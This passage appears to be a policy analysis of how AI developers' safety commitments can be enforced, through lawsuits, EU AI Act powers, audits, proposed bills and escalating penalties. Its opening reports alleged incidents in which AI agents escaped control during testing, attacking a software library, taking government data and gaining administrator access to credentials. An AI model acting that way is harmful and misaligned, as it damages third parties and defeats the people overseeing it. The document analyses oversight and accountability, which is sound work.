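The complaint alleges that the attack was part of a pattern. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Headwaters Wire notes that the state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80", while Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents", according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

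What OpenAI counted as an incident matters more than these small differences. The cases Stanciuc lists from the complaint include agents that attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, agents that took data from Australian government websites, and agents that gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords. Some of the remaining incidents may have been equally serious and others may have been brief escapes with no consequences, so the total gives little idea of the danger without a description of each one.

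The figure also does not show that OpenAI is less careful than its competitors. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not look, and California has not publicly made the same demand of any other developer. To compare developers, a regulator would need a common definition of an incident and a way to check that each company had searched properly.

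The state says OpenAI has made its own record hard to assess. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) presents this alleged obstruction as a central part of the case. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

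Pusateri also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This objection has some support, since METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the whole industry uses the same weak methods, OpenAI can defend against the nuisance claim by arguing that its precautions were normal. But a common practice can still be unreasonable, and the argument does not address the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

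The suit could also affect how much other developers disclose. OpenAI gave the state its figure of more than 80 incidents, and the state then used it against the company. A rival with a similar record might decide it is safer not to count its incidents. Lower penalties for self-reporting, as Kaplow and Shavell proposed, would reduce this risk, but California has not published a policy of offering them for AI incidents. Its complaint does treat OpenAI's alleged failure to provide information as an aggravating fact.

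### Other suits and investigations

Other states had acted before California sued. On 3 August, less than a month after the attack, Iowa's attorney general announced that she was leading a group of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states wrote in their letter that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws, which is a suspicion and not yet a legal claim. Later that month Alabama, a member of the group, issued a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

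Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT users, including self-harm and violence, and accuses the company of falsely assuring users that the product was safe. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing Altman personally could deter executives who would not have to pay a corporate fine themselves.

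The Florida case may be easier to fit into consumer law than a case about a safety framework. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers may rely on that when deciding whether to allow it. Few customers read a company's policy on testing unreleased models, and the people whom a failed test endangers may not be customers at all. California tries to address this by adding the nuisance claim, which protects the general public.

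On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They also rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, but they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their evidence includes warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. This is a much larger request than California's, which seeks a remedy for particular conduct by one company. The nonprofits would need to persuade a judge that developing such models is unlawful in itself. Using the leaders' warnings as evidence could also make other executives less willing to speak openly about risk.

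The FTC could act against broken AI pledges under the same ban on deceptive practices that it applied to privacy policies. In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, asked the agency to investigate OpenAI and seek an injunction. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) contrasts OpenAI's claim to advance "safe and beneficial" AI with the secrecy of its models. The FTC does not have to act on such a request, and "safe and beneficial" is too general a claim to support a strong case. A broken promise to run a named test before every release would support a stronger one.

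### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, does not have to show that anyone was misled. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Those with the most capable models, which the law presumes to be any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If the Commission's AI Office has doubts about a model, it can take these steps:

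1. It can open a structured dialogue with the company and request documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a severe risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company has to give them access.
3. The Commission can then require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a company that deliberately or negligently breaks its duties, gives false information, refuses access or ignores a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

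The Commission does not have to take these steps in order, but they resemble an enforcement pyramid with a severe measure, recall, near the top. A recall could cost a leading developer far more than a fine. The €15 million alternative also partly corrects the weakness of percentage fines against young companies. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million.

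Before the Commission orders a company to act, the AI Office can hold a separate dialogue in which the company may offer its own measures against a severe risk. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. An FTC settlement makes a company's new promises binding in much the same way, but the Commission doesn't have to wait for the company to deceive anyone.

The voluntary part of the system is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. The Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the code itself. But a company that leaves the code must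 still comply with the Act, so it gains less from dropping a commitment than the platforms did when they cut back their promises on disinformation.

The code also covers incidents that SB 53 leaves out. Signatories promise to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it, whether or not anyone was injured. This promise is less certain to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the Act mainly governs models on the EU market and one of the models in that test was unreleased.

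The Commission began using its new powers in August 2026 by sending companies requests for information, though reports differ on the date. It is also still gathering facts in its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. A request does not mean the Commission suspects a breach. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The company can appeal any fine to the EU's Court of Justice.

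The Commission's success at enforcement will depend partly on its staff. It says the AI Office has more than 125 people, but they also work on research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act, so only some are available to examine frontier models. Those examiners need skills for which developers pay far more than the Commission does. Outside experts can fill some of the gaps if the Commission finds enough who do not also depend on the developers for work.

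## Proposals for checking AI commitments and scaling penalties

The White House, like the European Commission, needs outside experts to examine AI developers. On 3 December 2026 the chairs of a White House task force and leaders of AI companies agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These auditors will learn far more if they can read test records than if they see only an organisation chart, and even a damning report will change little if nobody has to act on it.

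### Checking a company against its own framework

A third-party compliance review independently assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sets out the choices a company faces when it voluntarily commissions such a review.

No existing type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run a review and protect a client's secrets, but have little experience with the most capable AI models. METR and Apollo Research, which test such models, had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two types of firm. Auditing experience does not guarantee a reliable review, however. PwC reported shortly before the Cambridge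 Analytica scandal that Facebook's privacy controls were working.

The reviewer could draw on four kinds of evidence:

- structural: organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements by managers;
- procedural: process documents, internal reports and approval emails;
- operational: staff interviews, meetings the reviewer attends, and walkthroughs of a task from start to finish;
- technical: test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of a model.

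An organisation chart shows who is supposed to approve a release, but a reviewer needs emails, interviews or logs to find out whether that person saw the test results before approving it.

The reviewer also has to turn the framework's promises into questions with clear answers. One way is to draw up a list of controls, which are specific measures that a company either has or lacks. In Homewood and colleagues' example, a company wants its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe) to remain accurate after release. Five controls support this aim:

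1. Two named employees monitor the safety case.
2. The engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents.
3. Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
4. The company reviews possible threats every quarter.
5. Staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls for each aim and records any failures. But a company could pass all five even if its safety case is wrong. This is probably why certification failed to improve Responsible Care. The list would be stronger with a control on results, such as having an outsider rerun a sample of the safety tests and get similar scores.

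After the review, the company decides what to publish and whether to delay anything. Before the review, it could name the areas that matter most, such as how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and say which releases it would postpone until it fixed a breach in those areas. However, Homewood and colleagues let the company choose which of the reviewer's findings to accept, so a company in a hurry could reject the one finding that would stop its release.

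They describe three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI testing firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework's own wording | Short list of controls | Detailed list of controls |
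| Public disclosure | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| Delay after a failure | None | Until the company complies in a few key areas | Until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

Homewood and colleagues consider the first two levels realistic for a leading developer's first review. Under the minimalist version, the public would learn almost nothing, because the company could keep a bad result secret. Even the comprehensive version happens only once a year. A review before each major release would catch more, but companies would probably resist it because it could delay the release.

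### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that would also compare a company's practices with the law and industry best practice. The auditor would examine the whole company, because checking one well-protected product can miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance, meaning how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion.

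| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
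| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as an early goal for the leaders. Level 1 is probably too weak for enforcing a safety framework, because the auditor largely trusts the company's statements and could easily miss a promised test that the company had skipped and concealed. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads the records of its release decisions. One sample conclusion for this level is that the company followed its "release gate" for a particular model. A regulator would need this kind of finding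 to prove or rule out a skipped procedure.

Two other features would make evasion harder. The auditor's conclusion would lapse if the company made a major change to the model or its safeguards. And if the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. Companies would then gain less by withholding records, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and require disclosure of other financial ties. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. Several contributors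 to the proposal work for organisations that could sell such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant expertise but also an interest in its adoption.

### Audits completed and auditors hired

Few audits of this kind have taken place. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and G42 had committed by 2025 to commission compliance reviews. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported early pilots at level 1 but expected level 2 to need further investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if significant investment began soon.

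The White House accord could produce the next audits. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and that it has no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026) reports that each must set up an internal safety team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must adopt standards for its internal controls and create an independent committee to review its compliance with the accord. The signatories have not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls will monitor.

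If a company names its auditor, outsiders can easily check whether it hired one by the deadline, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract for the minimalist review, and the reported terms would not require it to publish the result or delay a release.

### Proposals in California

California's SB 53 already requires companies to follow their frameworks, but it gives the state few ways to check that they do. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law lacks an independent audit requirement, a dedicated regulator and a power to prohibit deployment. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators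 removed that requirement.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify what they say. The report calls for California to strengthen its network of organisations that can evaluate models, make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first.

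Another proposal would extend SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes to a framework by requiring the company to list every change, with the old and new wording side by side. This would have exposed all the silent revisions that Zhu found. The list would be easy to produce, because ordinary software can compare two documents. But someone would still have to read it, and it would not show whether a change made the public less safe.

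In November 2026 the state government recommended going much further. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the plan:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now choose for themselves.
- Independent organisations would test models and verify compliance throughout training, development and release.
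- Companies would report more kinds of incident and have a verified plan for shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

These are recommendations, but Newsom has already signed two related laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), legislators introduced AB 1 on 7 December, which would add to SB 53 both evaluators inside companies and stronger enforcement. The attorney general, who would enforce it, is a co-sponsor.

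### Bills before Congress

Three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who checks the models | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or public use |
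| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve an advanced model before its release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act addresses the most weaknesses in AI companies' voluntary commitments. It covers models that companies use only internally, such as the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face attack. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Its main drawback is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model.

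Approval before release also depends on the regulator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar plan, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's ability to apply it. An understaffed agency must either delay harmless models or approve models it has barely examined.

Supporters of private verifiers think competing companies would keep up better than a government. In a press release published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom praised the original FRONTIER Act and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition would encourage faster and cheaper methods, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose the verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment might be faster and more independent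 because there are only about five leading developers.

### A worked example of rising penalties

In a hypothetical case, a large developer's framework promises an assessment of loss-of-control risk before every release. On 1 March, the developer releases a model, and its public report contains no such assessment.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the company did the assessment but left it out of the report, which would break SB 53's disclosure duty, or never did it, which would break its duty to follow the framework. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the disclosure duty covers both summaries of such assessments and their results.

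| Date and step | Who acts | Evidence | Power in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March: private query | Attorney general | The framework and the public report | Exists, with a subpoena if the company will not answer |
| 20 March: 30 days to do the assessment | Attorney general | The company's admission that it skipped it | No correction order in SB 53, but the company can agree to a date |
| 21 April: public notice | Attorney general | The missed deadline | Partial: the state can announce an investigation or a suit, but a court decides whether there was a breach |
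| 1 May: outside review at the company's cost | Auditor chosen by the state | Emails, test records, interviews and the model | Missing from SB 53, though a settlement could include it |
| 1 September: fine | Court, at the attorney general's request | The auditor's report | Exists, up to $1 million per violation |
| 1 October: halt on further releases | Regulator or court | The assessment is still missing, or shows an unacceptable risk | Missing from SB 53; a court might order it under the Unfair Competition Law |

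The private query lets the company correct an honest mistake, such as a missing page, without public embarrassment. If the mistake was more serious, customers and rivals would learn from the notice what the attorney general alleges, though the notice would carry less authority than an official finding. The outside review would need to reach at least level 2 in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, because the auditor could not rely on the company's own statements alone.

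The middle of this sequence depends on the company's cooperation, and the fine at the end is small. Suppose skipping the assessment gained the company $50 million, as in the earlier deterrence example, and the state had a 50% chance of noticing. The expected cost of the maximum fine and a $1 million review would be only $1 million. If a halt cost the company $50 million a month, it would have to last almost two months for the total expected cost to match the gain. Nearly all of the deterrence would therefore come from the halt. The European Commission already has the power to impose one, along with most of the other powers California lacks, and its maximum fine is far higher.

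A company that reports its own breach should face a lower penalty, as Kaplow and Shavell proposed. In this example, waiving the whole fine would save the company at most $1 million, which is probably too little to persuade anyone to confess. The state could offer more by promising confidentiality or a shorter halt. It should not waive the assessment, because the risk is the same whoever reports the breach.

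The order of the steps should also depend on the danger. If earlier tests showed that the model could evade human control, a regulator should start with the halt and investigate afterwards. Because the company may replace the model before the sequence ends, the company's compliance record should carry over to its next model. A developer that ignored a public notice would then face an outside review before its next release, instead of another private query.

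### Leaks, costs and captured reviewers

Companies have good reason to worry about sharing secrets with outsiders. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer with access to model weights or security plans would be an attractive target for a hostile government. A company can limit the danger by recording which files each reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive material on its own premises. Technology can also let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. A review may improve security by finding weaknesses before an attacker does.

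Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to SB 53's strictest duties. The same audit could be a serious burden for a small company, since some of the work is the same regardless of company size. This supports lighter requirements for companies with far less capable models, though a small company with a dangerous model would still need a thorough review.

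Reviewers may go easy on a company that pays them. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly after a package of changes that included random assignment and payment from a central fund. AI has so few leading developers that independence is hard to achieve even with a central fund. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist firm with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each.

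Experts also move between companies and those who oversee them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before someone moves between a developer and its auditor, but accept that a long one might leave too few qualified people. A public body that inspects auditors would help, provided it could remove bad ones. An earlier version of SB 813 called for procedures to suspend or terminate an auditor's registration, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

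Employees may also hide problems from an honest reviewer. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may fear retaliation, and may also fear that a written finding could later help prove negligence in court. Anonymous interviews can reduce the fear of retaliation. Lower official penalties for problems that a company discloses and fixes would only partly reduce the fear of legal consequences, because victims could still sue.

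### Vaguer promises and penalties that come too late

Reviews and fines could also encourage companies to write vaguer promises. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check, so that a company could not pass a review by making only vague promises. Publishing that list would embarrass the company but would not require it to write clearer commitments.

A legal minimum, like the one behind the EU's fine against X, would be more effective. A coalition of organisations asked the Senate for mandatory government standards and independent audits in a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. But a fixed standard can soon be out of date. ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let an agency adjust which models, incidents and parts of a framework it covers, because amending a statute can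 take years. Companies could still promise more than the minimum, but they might be reluctant if breaking any extra promise carried the same fine. A regulator could therefore punish false claims about extra measures severely, while letting companies withdraw a measure openly and with notice.

Penalties may also arrive after the harm. In the worked example, the public could use the model for seven months before the state halted anything. Requiring approval before release would avoid this delay, but would not help with a model that escapes during testing. Someone would have to check the safeguards before the test began, and evaluators inside the company could do this. They would need the authority to stop a test as well as observe it, since years of warnings from inspectors achieved little at Peach Bottom.
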